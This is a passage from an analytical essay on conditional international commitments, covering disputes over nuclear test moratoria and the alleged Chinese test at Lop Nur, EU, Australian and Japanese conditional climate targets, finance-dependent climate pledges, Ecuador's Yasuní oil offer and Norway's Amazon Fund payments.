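Vladimir Putin replied on 5 November 2025 that Russia had always kept to its obligations under the CTBT and had no plans to abandon them, but would have to respond if the United States or another party to the treaty tested. He also told his ministries and intelligence services to gather information and draw up proposals on whether to begin preparing for tests. His defence minister, Andrei Belousov, recommended starting preparations at once and said the Arctic site on Novaya Zemlya could be ready at short notice. Four days later the Kremlin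 stressed that Putin had not ordered any tests and that Russia's moratorium remained in place, according to India TV's *Russia reaffirms commitment to nuclear test ban amid Trump’s remarks*.

If Belousov was right about Novaya Zemlya's readiness, the United States would be the side less ready to test, as it was in 1961. An American president who ordered a full test might have to wait two years or more, and Russia could use the order as its reason to prepare, or even to test first.

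### The charge against China

On 6 February 2026 the American under secretary of state for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first direct American accusation that China had broken its obligations as a signatory of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. DiNanno also said that China was preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons, and that it had hidden its explosions by decoupling, which means setting them off in underground cavities to muffle the seismic signal. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests.

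On 17 February, DiNanno's colleague Christopher Yeaw said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at Lop Nur, around 450 miles away. He said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), but independent experts did not immediately agree.

| Who examined the event | What they concluded |
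|---|---|
| US State Department | A single explosion, consistent with a nuclear test |
| CTBT organisation | Two very small events twelve seconds apart, with a cause that its data alone cannot establish |
| NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation | One small signal that resembles an explosion but could be an earthquake |
| Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank | Satellite images that neither support nor disprove the charge |

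They also disagreed about the location. Yeaw placed the event at the test site, the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) put the two recorded events more than 100 kilometres away, and NORSAR said it could not determine the location precisely.

The signal NORSAR found had strong compressional waves and weaker shear waves, which move the ground from side to side. That pattern is typical of an explosion, but an earthquake can look the same, particularly when only one good station has recorded it and analysts cannot compare recordings from other directions.

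Decoupling makes the problem much worse. According to the National Academies study of 2012, a cavity in salt has reduced the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of up to 70. For hard rock such as that at Lop Nur, the study's expected factor was 20 to 40, which would make a 300-ton test look like one of roughly 8 to 15 tons. Seismologists with recordings of earlier tests at the same site might detect so small an explosion but would struggle to identify it. Yeaw himself said it was impossible to tell the explosion's size from the seismic data. By September American officials were describing it as a ten-ton explosion, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

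Even a real test of this size would have limited uses. The National Academies judged that explosions below 100 tons could help with safety and with simple low-yield bombs, and that those between 100 tons and a kiloton could help a country improve its designs and try out compact weapons. Such tests might matter to China, which has fairly little test data, but it is much harder to see what the United States would learn from them.

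### How an unprovable accusation can act as a trigger

A nuclear explosion too small for the monitoring network to identify still breaks the zero-yield rule, but outsiders may never be able to tell whether it happened. A government that judges for itself whether a condition has been met can declare at any time that a rival has broken the rule, and the rival has no way to prove that it hasn't.

Suppose that a faint signal like the one from June 2020 is three times as likely to come from a secret test as from an earthquake (an invented figure). An observer who had put the chance of a Chinese test at 10 per cent should raise it to 25 per cent, while one who started at 60 per cent should raise it to 82 per cent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same data, but they still disagree about whether a test probably took place. The signal does little to settle the matter, because each observer's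 conclusion depends mostly on how much they trusted China beforehand.

The suspicion that a rival is using decoupling to muffle its explosions also makes an accusation of testing harder to rebut. A weak signal normally counts as evidence that no significant test took place, but a muffled test would produce one too, so China cannot cite it as proof of innocence.

The obvious way to settle the question would be to send inspectors to Lop Nur. The treaty would allow this if it were in force, but the United States, which made the accusation, and China, which is accused, are among the nine countries preventing it from entering into force. The United States complains that the zero-yield rule is unverifiable, yet both countries help keep the best means of verification out of use by not ratifying the treaty.

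The accusation may still be true and sincere. A government with good secret intelligence might be unable to publish it, and a rule requiring public proof would completely protect a government that cheated carefully. But a sincere government and one looking for an excuse to test would make the same accusation. Moscow's 1961 complaint about French tests concerned explosions that everybody agreed had taken place, so other governments could judge how good an excuse it was. They cannot do this with the charge against China. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), a briefing from a Polish research institute, reports that no other government had confirmed the charge by mid-February.

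Responding to an alleged test can also give other states a clear reason to resume testing. If the United States answered the alleged Chinese test with a full-scale explosion in Nevada, seismologists around the world would detect it, and Russia's stated condition for resuming tests would clearly be met. Russia's ambassador in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, warned in February that an American withdrawal from the moratorium would set off a "domino effect", as AFP's *Russia says new US nuclear tests could spur dangerous 'domino effect'* (2026) reported. He had an obvious interest in discouraging the United States, but American opponents of testing predict much the same thing.

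### The position in late 2026

American officials continued to suggest that the United States would test, without making clear what kind of test they meant. Yeaw said in February that the country would not remain at an "intolerable disadvantage", and AFP reported Washington's assertion that it would resume testing to match the alleged Russian and Chinese explosions. On 24 September the Russian Foreign Ministry said it was particularly alarmed by American statements about starting preparations for tests, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (2026). Six days later the United States set off a chemical explosion in a Nevada tunnel. NNSA (2026) said the experiment would help American sensors detect decoupled tests, and repeated the accusation against China. Better detection would reduce the number of cases in which nobody can prove whether a test took place, so the experiment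 was probably the most useful American response so far.

Governments made some attempts to address the dispute through talks. On 1 May the United States, Britain and France proposed that the five powers discuss monitoring tests of any size. CNN reported in October that American officials had discussed reciprocal visits to test sites with China, and that China had suggested visits to weapons laboratories instead. Senior Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association that they had not proposed any such exchange. The five powers met privately in New York that week and published nothing about their discussions.

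On 8 October Yeaw gave a presentation at the United Nations that several diplomats called confrontational. The American mission had advertised it by saying that the world had been "hoodwinked" into believing in a norm against nuclear testing. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supports the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), replied the next day that "two nuclear wrongs don't make a right". In his speech, *The CTBT at 30*, he conceded that very small explosions could escape detection and called for voluntary checks at the old test sites until the treaty comes into force.

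Russia kept to its conditional promise. On 24 September its Foreign Ministry repeated Putin's statement of November 2025 word for word, RIA Novosti reported. The condition covers only "full-scale" tests by parties to the treaty. This seems to leave out subcritical experiments and the tiny explosions that the United States alleges, and it excludes tests by North Korea, India or Pakistan. These limits make it a better trigger than the Soviet pledge of 1959, which referred vaguely to "the Western Powers". But Putin promised only an "adequate" response and did not say whether this meant a test.

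Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's ambassador to international organisations in Vienna, stated Russia's condition more loosely on 15 November. He said Russia would have to respond if the United States "or other states" tested, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti (2026), and did not limit this to full-scale tests or to parties to the treaty. He also said the United States did not and could not have proof of secret Russian or Chinese tests. The claim that it could not have proof is weaker than it sounds, because the limits of the monitoring network would make proof hard to find even if the tests had taken place.

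## Emission targets to be raised if other countries acted

Promises about nuclear tests were usually promises to pause testing, and a rival could end the pause. In climate policy, governments have more often promised a modest cut unconditionally and a deeper one with an activation condition, which was that other countries commit to their own cuts. The European Union and Australia made such offers around the Copenhagen climate summit of December 2009, and Japan made its whole target conditional. None of the three made deeper cuts as a result of other countries meeting its condition.

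### Why countries wait for each other

Carbon dioxide warms the whole planet wherever it is emitted, so a country that cuts its emissions pays for the cuts itself but shares the benefit with everyone.

Suppose that ten equal blocs could each spend €33 billion on an emissions cut that prevents €100 billion of damage, spread evenly among the ten. (The €33 billion is a real estimate of what the EU's deeper cut would have cost in 2020, and the other figures are invented.) A bloc that acts alone avoids only €10 billion of damage, so it loses €23 billion. If all ten act, each avoids €100 billion of damage and gains €67 billion after costs. But a bloc that leaves the cuts to the other nine avoids €90 billion of damage and pays nothing, so each is tempted to do that.

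This is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players, which is harder to police than one with two. If one bloc cheats and another retaliates by emitting more, the extra emissions also harm the eight that kept their word.

Governments also worry about carbon leakage, in which factories that pay for their emissions lose business to factories abroad that don't, so some of the emissions move abroad too. A conditional target deals with both problems in principle, because no country has to make the expensive cut until its competitors are making one too.

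### The EU's offer

In the European Council's *Presidency Conclusions* of March 2007, the EU's heads of government endorsed a 30 per cent cut in greenhouse gas emissions from 1990 levels by 2020, as part of a global agreement, "provided that other developed countries commit themselves to comparable emission reductions". The more advanced developing countries would also have to contribute "adequately". Until such an agreement was reached, the EU had a "firm independent commitment" to cut emissions by at least 20 per cent.

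The EU repeated the offer at Copenhagen and submitted it to the United Nations in January 2010. By then the condition covered developing countries in general, according to *Quantified economy-wide emissions targets for 2020*, the UN climate secretariat's list of pledges.

The EU would judge for itself whether others had done enough. In October 2009 its environment ministers set out how they would assess other developed countries in *EU position for the Copenhagen Climate Conference* (Council of the European Union, 2009). The criteria were each country's ability to pay, its potential for cutting emissions, what it had already done, and its population trends and total emissions. The ministers promised a "balanced combination" of these criteria but gave no weights or threshold, so no other government could work out what it had to do to obtain the deeper European cut.

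Even after a favourable judgement, that cut would have required new legislation. The European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 406/2009/EC* (2009) set the procedure for sectors such as transport, heating and farming. Once the EU had signed an international agreement requiring cuts of more than 20 per cent, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, would have three months to report on eight subjects, including other countries' commitments and the competitiveness of European industry. It would then propose legislation "if appropriate", but the target would stay at 20 per cent unless Parliament and the member states passed that legislation.

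### What counted as comparable

Countries measured their cuts from different years, which made the cuts hard to compare. *Post-2012 climate regime* (Duscha, Graichen and colleagues, 2010), a study for the German environment agency, converted the Copenhagen pledges to common base years. The table shows some of the results, excluding emissions from forests and land use. Where a country made more than one offer, the figures range from the least to the most ambitious.

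| Country | Pledge for 2020 | Change from 1990 | Change from 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 20% or 30% below 1990 | −20% or −30% | −14% or −24% |
| United States | 17% below 2005 | −4% | −17% |
| Canada | 17% below 2005 | +3% | −17% |
| Japan | 25% below 1990 | −25% | −30% |
| Australia | 5%, 15% or 25% below 2000 | +13%, +1% or −11% | −11%, −21% or −30% |
| Russia | 15% or 25% below 1990 | −15% or −25% | +33% or +17% |

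The American pledge was a fifth the size of the EU's firm commitment when measured from 1990, but slightly larger when measured from 2005. The EU could defend the 1990 baseline by saying that it deserved credit for earlier cuts, and the Americans could reply that much of the European reduction came from the collapse of heavy industry in the former communist countries.

Duscha and colleagues also calculated fair shares under twelve combinations of criteria. The pledges of Norway and Switzerland were more ambitious than any of these required, and those of Australia, New Zealand, Japan and the EU were roughly in line. The United States, Canada, Russia and Ukraine fell short. A strict judge could therefore reasonably have found that the EU's condition had not been met, mainly because of the United States.

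### Why the EU stayed at 20 per cent

The Copenhagen conference ended without a binding treaty. In May 2010 the European Commission's *Analysis of options to move beyond 20% greenhouse gas emission reductions* concluded that the conditions for moving to 30 per cent were "clearly not met". Even the developed countries' highest offers added up to a cut of only 18 per cent from 1990 levels, according to Duscha and colleagues, whereas the EU had proposed 30 per cent for the group. The next global agreement, reached in Paris in 2015, covered the years after 2020.

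But the Commission's figures strengthened the case for moving to 30 per cent anyway. In 2008 it had expected the 20 per cent target to cost at least €70 billion in 2020. After a recession reduced emissions, it lowered that estimate to €48 billion and put the cost of a 30 per cent cut at €81 billion. The 30 per cent cut was therefore expected to cost €11 billion more than the 20 per cent cut had been in 2008, although the EU's economy was now weaker.

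In July 2010 the climate ministers of Britain, France and Germany wrote in newspapers in all three countries to call for a 30 per cent target. According to the UK government's *Huhne makes European push on climate change*, they argued that 20 per cent was too weak to encourage investment in green technology and that a "wait and see" policy would leave Europe behind. The Local's *Berlin, Paris and London call for deeper CO2 cuts* (2010) noted that the ministers did not explicitly say the EU should act alone. But their argument undermined the conditional offer. If the deeper cut would benefit Europe whatever others did, the EU had no good reason to withhold it, and other countries had little reason to make cuts in exchange for it.

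Business groups called the idea "absurd", "alarming" and "naive", according to European Sources Online's *Ministers toughen stance on emissions* (2010). The think tank cep made a more careful objection in *CO2 Reduction beyond 20% (Communication)*, arguing that acting alone would cost the EU money without helping the climate. That would be true only if nearly all the avoided emissions moved abroad. The Commission expected a much smaller effect. It estimated that going from 20 to 30 per cent would reduce output in most energy-intensive industries by about another 1 per cent, as long as they kept their free emission permits. The worst-hit chemical producers would lose 3.5 per cent of their output in all, up from 2.4 per cent under the existing target.

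The European Parliament backed an unconditional 30 per cent emissions cut in November 2010 but could not agree to repeat the call the following summer. Centre-right members, including British Conservatives who defied their prime minister, amended a new report to support the 30 per cent cut only "provided that conditions are right". The Independent's *Conservative MEPs defeat new climate change targets* reports that the report's author, the Dutch Green Bas Eickhout, then recommended rejecting it because opponents had "hijacked" it. Parliament rejected it by 347 votes to 258, according to its *Analysis of options to move beyond 20% greenhouse gas emission reductions* (2011). The non-binding 2010 resolution remained Parliament's position.

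Poland was the firmest opponent among the governments. In June 2011 it blocked a joint statement by environment ministers because it would not accept even a reference to 25 per cent, according to Agence Europe's *Poland puts brakes on roadmap 2050* (2011). In March 2012 it blocked another over milestones for 2030 and 2040 that the other 26 members supported. The Polish minister argued that it was too early to set them when the United States and China had not agreed to curb their emissions. But Poland might well have resisted whatever those countries did, because it generated 88 per cent of its electricity from coal, according to DW's *Poland vetoes EU CO2 targets* (2012). A government outside the EU that considered doing more in return for the 30 per cent could not be sure that the EU would deliver it.

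### What happened to EU emissions

By 2012, EU emissions were already 19.2 per cent below their 1990 level, according to the European Commission (2014). In 2019 they were 24 per cent below it, according to European Environment Agency figures reported in Agence Europe's *EU emissions continue to fall, but further efforts are needed by 2030*. Preliminary data in Agence Europe's *EU has collectively met its 2020 targets, but more effort is needed* put them 31 per cent below it in 2020, or 34 per cent after subtracting the carbon that forests and land absorb.

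The EU therefore reached its conditional target in the final year without adopting it. Emissions fell by about a tenth between 2019 and 2020. EnergyVille, a Belgian research centre that contributed to the agency's report, says the Covid-19 pandemic was a major cause of the fall, but that its share is uncertain.

In 2010 the Commission calculated that under a 30 per cent target the EU's own emissions would fall by only 25 per cent, with foreign carbon credits and permits saved from earlier years making up the rest. By 2019, before the pandemic, those emissions had fallen by 24 per cent. The EU had made nearly all the domestic cuts that the deeper target was expected to require. It had used in bargaining a cut that it would largely make anyway, although nobody could be sure of that in 2009.

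### Australia's three steps and Japan's single one

Australia promised to cut its emissions by 5 per cent from 2000 levels by 2020 whatever other countries did. The target would go up to 15 per cent under a global agreement in which major developing economies promised to restrain their emissions substantially and advanced economies made commitments comparable to Australia's. It would go to 25 per cent if countries agreed on a deal capable of holding greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at or below the equivalent of 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide.

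This was a better design than the EU's, because a moderate effort by others could prompt a moderate response. Australia had also partly addressed the problem of who judges whether the conditions have been met, by setting up an independent advisory body, the Climate Change Authority. The Authority reviewed the target in February 2014 and found that the conditions for going beyond 5 per cent had been met. It recommended a cut of 15 per cent, plus another 4 percentage points that Australia could cover with credit left over from an earlier climate treaty.

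The government kept the target at 5 per cent. It had come to power the previous September and was already trying to abolish the Authority. An independent assessor can make it more embarrassing for a government to ignore its own condition. But the Authority could only advise, and the ministers it advised had not made the original promise.

Japan offered a cut of 25 per cent from 1990 levels, on the premise that all major economies would join a "fair and effective" framework and agree on ambitious targets. Unlike the EU and Australia, it did not promise a smaller cut if that condition wasn't met. In November 2013 it replaced the offer with a cut of 3.8 per cent from 2005 levels, which meant emissions about 3 per cent higher than in 1990. The original offer was equivalent to a 30 per cent cut from 2005 levels.

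The main reason for the change was the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011, after which Japan shut down its reactors and burned more fossil fuel. Japan would probably have abandoned an unconditional target too, but the condition made this easier because it could say that the framework it had asked for had never come about.

### Whether the offers gave any leverage

There is little sign that the EU's conditional offer gave rivals a reason to do more, as supporters of such offers argue they do. Duscha and colleagues found that most countries' pledges after Copenhagen were quite similar to those they had made before it. The Local reported that the other industrial powers had not reciprocated.

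Two countries changed their targets around that time, but neither seems to have been responding to the EU. Japan raised its target from 8 to 25 per cent in September 2009, after a party that had campaigned on the higher figure won an election. In January 2010, Canada weakened its target to match the United States, replacing a cut of 20 per cent from 2006 levels with one of 17 per cent from 2005 levels. The American target depended on climate legislation that Congress never passed.

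Several countries copied the form of the EU's offer. Switzerland promised a cut of 20 per cent, or 30 per cent on a condition worded almost identically to the EU's, and Liechtenstein did much the same. This left governments waiting for one another. The EU's higher target depended on comparable commitments from Australia and others, while Australia's depended on comparable commitments from advanced economies, including the EU. Some offers would also have changed very little. Russia would promise its deeper cut of 25 per cent only if all the major emitters made legally binding commitments, but Duscha and colleagues projected that its emissions would be below the level this required in any case.

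The EU's additional cut was also too small to change a large country's policy. It was about 1 per cent of world emissions, so the United States could hardly have justified an expensive climate law to obtain it. No government could have obtained it alone, because the condition covered developed countries as a group and also developing countries. Even if the United States had doubled its pledge, the EU could still have objected to Canada's or China's.

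Critics of the offer believed an unconditional one would have worked better. In Greens/EFA's *New study dispels myth of EU's claimed climate policy leadership* (2009), the Finnish Green Satu Hassi predicted that an immediate move to at least 30 per cent "would catalyse improved commitments from other countries". The EU never tried this, so the prediction is untested. The EU had offered an unconditional 20 per cent since 2007 without any other country obviously matching it, which is a reason for some doubt. It also held back the extra ten points for a decade and got nothing in return, which weakens the opponents' case for waiting too.

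### How many countries met their targets

Eskander (2024), in *Revisiting Copenhagen climate mitigation targets*, tracked the carbon dioxide emissions of 34 countries, counting both what each emitted on its own territory and what was emitted abroad to produce its imports. Twelve missed their targets. Another seven, including France and Poland, met them at home while their imports raised emissions elsewhere. The remaining fifteen, including Germany, Britain and the United States, met them without shifting emissions abroad.

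Five of the twelve countries that missed their pledges were outside the EU (Australia, Canada, Japan, Norway and Switzerland). All five had made at least part of their pledge depend on other countries. These conditions may not explain the failures, because the American pledge was also conditional and the United States met it even though the legislation it depended on had failed. The other seven were EU members, which shared a joint target that the EU as a whole comfortably beat.

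The study does not isolate the effect of conditionality. That would require comparing similar countries that made conditional and unconditional pledges, and there are few such pairs. Eskander found that the countries that succeeded did so mainly by using less energy per unit of output and switching to cleaner sources. These changes depend on many things besides the wording of a pledge, as Japan's reactors show. The results also cover only carbon dioxide, whereas the pledges included other greenhouse gases, so a country's official accounts may show a different result.

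### The EU's target for 2040

The argument that Europe should not get too far ahead of its competitors returned in the debate over the EU's 2040 emissions target. The EU's scientific advisers had recommended cutting emissions by 90 to 95 per cent from 1990 levels, entirely within Europe. By the spring of 2025, Italy, Poland and Hungary were pressing for a weaker target, and Germany's new government wanted to count carbon credits bought abroad towards the target, according to *EU Missing in Action?*, an analysis by Petroni, Moisio and Heck for the research group Climate Action Tracker.

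In July 2025 the Commission proposed cutting emissions to 90 per cent below 1990 levels by 2040, with foreign credits worth up to 3 per cent of 1990 emissions counting towards the target from 2036. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's New Climate Targets and the Return of Flexibility* (2025) describes how heavily the Commission relied on arguments about competitiveness. The climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, said the plan was "about regaining competitiveness". In December the member states and Parliament agreed on the 90 per cent target but raised the limit on credits to 5 per cent. The EU could therefore still emit 15 per cent of its 1990 level in 2040, rather than the 10 per cent allowed without credits.

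Neither this target nor the EU's latest NDC, its climate plan under the Paris Agreement, includes a higher figure that would apply if other countries acted. The NDC, submitted in November 2025, gives a range of 66.25 to 72.5 per cent for 2035. The range came from the EU's own unfinished argument about 2040, although it looks a little like the old 20 and 30 per cent. The lower figure lies on a straight line from the 2030 target of 55 per cent to net zero emissions in 2050, and the upper figure lies on a straight line from 55 per cent to 90 per cent in 2040.

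Other countries' behaviour can still affect the target, though less directly. Under the December agreement, the Commission must review progress every two years, considering competitiveness among other things, and may propose changing the 2040 figure. Whereas the EU said in 2009 that it would do more if others acted, it can now do less if it finds that acting ahead of them costs too much. This is closer to a withdrawal condition, though with an even vaguer trigger.

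The EU also puts pressure on other countries without holding back its own cuts. In 2010 the Commission considered making importers pay for the carbon emitted in producing their goods, and in 2026 the EU began to apply such a charge to products including steel, cement and fertiliser. It reduces the charge if the producer has already paid a carbon price at home. A country can therefore lower the charge on its exports by acting alone, whereas the 30 per cent offer required a group of countries to act together.

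## Climate pledges that depend on finance

Most developing countries have offered to cut their emissions further if somebody else pays, whereas the EU and Australia offered to do so if other countries cut theirs. Payment is also an activation condition, but it makes the pledge resemble an offer to sell emissions cuts. Developing countries usually address this offer to richer countries as a group, so no particular country has to answer it.

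### Two targets in one plan

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country writes its own climate plan, or NDC, and is supposed to submit a new one every five years. Many plans contain two targets. The unconditional target is what the country promises to do with its own resources, and the conditional target is a deeper cut it would make with foreign money, technology or training. The Agreement does not define either category, but it obliges developed countries to provide finance and recognises that more support will allow developing countries to aim higher.

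Ethiopia's 2021 plan is a fairly clear example. The government forecast that without new policies its emissions would reach 403.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2030. It promised to cut this by 14 per cent unconditionally, to 347.3 million tonnes, and by 68.8 per cent with foreign support, to 125.8 million. It estimated that the whole plan, including adaptation to a warmer climate, would cost $316 billion. Ethiopia would pay a fifth of that, leaving $252.8 billion for others.

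Ethiopia's pledge depends on about $25 billion a year in outside finance for a decade, when its entire economy produced roughly $100 billion a year. This is a quarter of the annual sum that rich countries had promised to all developing countries, although Ethiopia accounts for well under 1 per cent of world emissions. No donor had agreed to provide the money, and Ethiopia did not say how much it would cut emissions if only half of it arrived.

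Both targets are also cuts from forecast emissions. If the forecast was too high, Ethiopia could meet its unconditional target with little effort, and donors would be paying partly to prevent emissions that would never have happened.

Ethiopia's plan is more precise than most. *Conditional nationally determined contributions in the Paris Agreement* (Pauw, Castro and colleagues, 2020) analysed the 168 plans that governments had submitted by June 2019. Of these, 136, or about four in five, depended on at least one type of support, according to *Uncertainty about conditional NDCs heightens risks to the Paris Agreement*, a summary by the research network Climate Strategies. The researchers found that governments often did not define their conditions well. They also concluded that the conditional parts would cost more than the $100 billion a year that rich countries had promised, even if all of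 that money went to them.

A typical finance condition therefore has no clear trigger, and nobody has the job of judging whether donors have met it. The default is clearer, since a country that receives no money is committed only to its unconditional target, which may be very modest.

### What the conditional pledges would add

Every year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares countries' pledges with the cuts needed to limit warming. World emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025. If countries fully carried out their new plans, emissions would be 5 to 8 per cent lower by 2030 and 11 to 15 per cent lower by 2035, according to a summary of UNEP's 2026 report that an environmental blog reposted (Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026)). The lower figure in each range appears to cover only unconditional pledges and the higher one to include conditional pledges, since UNEP's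 separate estimates for the conditional case imply a cut of roughly 14 to 18 per cent by 2035.

| Case | Change from 2025 | Emissions in 2035 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional pledges only | −11% | 52.0 |
| Conditional pledges as well | −15% | 49.6 |
| Path that keeps warming below 2°C | −24% | 44.4 |
| Path that overshoots 1.5°C by the least | −45% | 32.1 |

The conditional pledges would cut emissions by a further 2.3 billion tonnes or so. That is nearly a third of the gap between the unconditional pledges and the 2°C path, but only about an eighth of the gap to the most ambitious path. PBL, the Dutch environmental agency, found a similar difference in *The new NDCs for 2035*. It expected emissions to fall 8 to 9 per cent below 2019 levels without the conditional pledges and 11 to 12 per cent with them. Funding every conditional target would therefore help noticeably but leave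 most of the gap, mainly because several of the largest emitters, including China, did not make their targets depend on aid.

*Global warming will breach 1.5°C* (Global Issues, 2026), a UN News story on the 2026 report, says warming would reach 2.6°C this century if countries delivered all their plans and kept up similar efforts afterwards, and 2.8°C under current policies. The previous year's edition (UNEP, 2025) gave separate figures for the two kinds of pledge, projecting up to 2.5°C if countries met only their unconditional pledges and up to 2.3°C if they also met their conditional ones.

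### A hundred billion dollars, two years late

At the Copenhagen summit in 2009, developed countries set themselves the goal of mobilising $100 billion a year by 2020 for climate action in developing countries, "in the context of meaningful mitigation actions and transparency on implementation". This tied the money loosely to developing countries' emissions cuts. Many of those cuts came to depend on the money, so either side could reasonably say it was waiting for the other.

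The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that keeps the official count, put the total at $83.3 billion in 2020, $89.6 billion in 2021 and $115.9 billion in 2022. Donors fell about $27 billion short over the first two years. They faced no penalty, because they had made the promise jointly and never agreed on each country's share.

Even the 2022 figure is disputed. More than two-thirds of the public money came as loans, which the OECD counts at face value even though the borrower has to repay them. The charity Oxfam counted only grants and the benefit of below-market interest rates, and reduced the total for projects whose climate purpose it thought donors had exaggerated. It put the true value at no more than $35 billion. A government deciding whether its condition has been met could honestly use either figure.

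The replacement goal, which governments agreed in Baku in November 2024, has similar weaknesses. Developed countries are to "take the lead" in raising at least $300 billion a year by 2035 from public and private sources, but again there are no national shares. If inflation averages 3 per cent a year, $300 billion in 2035 would be worth about $217 billion in 2024 prices, so the increase is closer to a doubling than a tripling. India's delegate called the outcome an optical illusion. Governments also called on everyone to work towards $1.3 trillion a year, the amount many developing countries had asked for.

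### The American withdrawal

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the Paris Agreement and revoked the country's plan for international climate finance. The Agreement requires a year's notice, so the withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026. No notice period applied to the finance, and within weeks of the order the administration had cancelled $4 billion in outstanding pledges to the Green Climate Fund, the main UN fund for climate finance. In January 2026 it announced that it would also leave the fund and the 1992 convention under which the Paris Agreement was adopted.

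In March 2025 the United States also pulled out of the Just Energy Transition Partnerships, in which groups of rich countries offered South Africa, Indonesia and Vietnam loans and grants to help them move away from coal. The other donors stayed in, but South Africa lost more than $1 billion in American pledges, most of it commercial loans.

The Biden administration said it provided about $11 billion in climate finance in 2024, roughly a tenth of the total that donors reported for 2022. The United States has close to half the combined economic output of the developed countries, so it had been giving far less than its share for years, and its exit removed less money than the size of its economy would suggest. But Britain, Germany and France were cutting their aid budgets at the same time and were poorly placed to replace that money.

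UNEP's 2025 report projected 1.9°C of warming if every country met both its plan and its long-term net zero target. A year later the figure was 2.1°C, mainly because of policy rollbacks in the United States, according to Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who contributed to the report. One country's reversal therefore raised projected warming by about as much as all the conditional pledges in the 2025 report were supposed to lower it, though both differences depend on rounded numbers.

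### Ecuador's offer to leave oil in the ground

Ecuador made the most ambitious attempt to get paid for restraint. In June 2007 its president, Rafael Correa, offered not to extract oil from three fields under Yasuní National Park if the rest of the world shared the cost. The fields, Ishpingo, Tambococha and Tiputini (together called ITT), lie beneath Amazon rainforest that is exceptionally rich in species. Groups of people who avoid contact with outsiders also live in the park.

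The government eventually set the price at $3.6 billion over 13 years, half of what it expected to earn from the oil. In August 2010 it set up a trust fund with the UN Development Programme to receive the money and spend it on renewable energy, conservation and social projects. Contributors would receive certificates entitling them to a refund if Ecuador ever drilled.

The fields held about 846 million barrels, equal to about ten days of world oil consumption, and the government calculated that burning the oil would release 407 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Donors would have paid $3.6 billion, or about $9 a tonne, which was less than the price of an EU emission permit at the time. The true price per tonne avoided was probably higher, because other producers could sell more oil if Ecuador sold less.

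By August 2013 the fund had received $13.3 million, or 0.37 per cent of the target. Ecuador counted about $116 million more in pledges, but these included debt relief and technical aid that would not have gone through the fund. On 15 August Correa cancelled the scheme, saying that the world had failed Ecuador. The National Assembly authorised drilling that October, and oil production began in 2016.

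Of the donors that held back, Germany mattered most, because its parliament had backed the idea in 2008 and Ecuador hoped it would give about $50 million a year. In 2010 a new development minister, Dirk Niebel, refused to pay into the fund. He objected to paying a country for not doing something, and feared that other oil producers would ask for the same. This fear was reasonable, since many countries have oil they could offer to leave in the ground.

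Ecuador also had trouble making its promise believable, because the promise was permanent and no president can bind all of their successors. The refund certificates were supposed to deal with this, but in December 2008 the government had defaulted on some of its foreign bonds, calling them illegitimate, although it could have paid. Correa also kept a "Plan B" to drill if the money did not come. He needed that threat because nobody would pay to prevent drilling that would never happen, but it made the offer look like blackmail to some donors. In early 2010 he publicly attacked the terms his own negotiators had reached for the fund, and his foreign minister resigned.

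The 2008 financial crisis had meanwhile made it harder for donor governments to justify large gifts at home. Each donor also had a strong incentive to let others pay, as countries generally do with emissions cuts.

### The referendum and the oil still flowing

Ecuadorians later voted to keep the ITT oil in the ground indefinitely, even though foreigners had declined to pay for this. The measure won 58.95 per cent of the vote in a referendum on 20 August 2023 and attached no condition about payment. The Constitutional Court had given the government a year to withdraw from the fields if it passed.

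The government closed the first of the block's 247 wells a year later and said the whole job would take until 2029 (Morales, 2024, *Gobierno de Ecuador cierra el primer pozo petrolero*). Progress since then has been slow. A blown fuse in September 2026 triggered emergency shutdowns at 161 wells in the block and cut output by about 25,000 barrels (Silva, 2026, *Fuse Failure Shuts 161 Ecuador Oil Wells at Referendum-Hit ITT Block*). At least that many wells, about two-thirds of the original number, were therefore still working three years after the vote. The campaign group Amazon Watch reported in *Three Years After Ecuador’s Historic Yasuní Vote, the Oil Still Flows* (2026) that members of the Waorani people, whose territory includes part of the park, marched in the town of Puyo to mark the anniversary. They wanted the government to dismantle the site faster (La República, 2026, *Indígenas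 Waorani de Ecuador exigen cumplir con cierre de bloque petrolero*).

The delay partly supports the donors who were sceptical in 2010. If a binding national vote could not quickly stop a government that needed the revenue, a UN certificate might not have done so either. But the money might have made a difference in 2013. No one had built wells yet, and Ecuador would have found it easier to stay out of the fields then than to leave them once the state relied on the income.

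### Norway's payments to the Amazon Fund

Brazil designed its offer to require much less trust from donors. In August 2008 it set up the Amazon Fund, which its national development bank manages, and Norway promised up to $1 billion. Brazil could collect donations only for deforestation it had already avoided.

To calculate how much Brazil can raise for a given year, officials subtract the area of Amazon forest cleared that year from the average for an earlier ten-year period. They assume that each hectare holds 100 tonnes of carbon, a deliberately low figure, and multiply the resulting carbon dioxide by $5 a tonne. In 2006, loggers and farmers cleared about 14,000 square kilometres, compared with an average of 19,500. The difference of 550,000 hectares comes to 55 million tonnes of carbon, or about 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Brazil could raise up to $1 billion on that year's result,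 though donors were free to give less.

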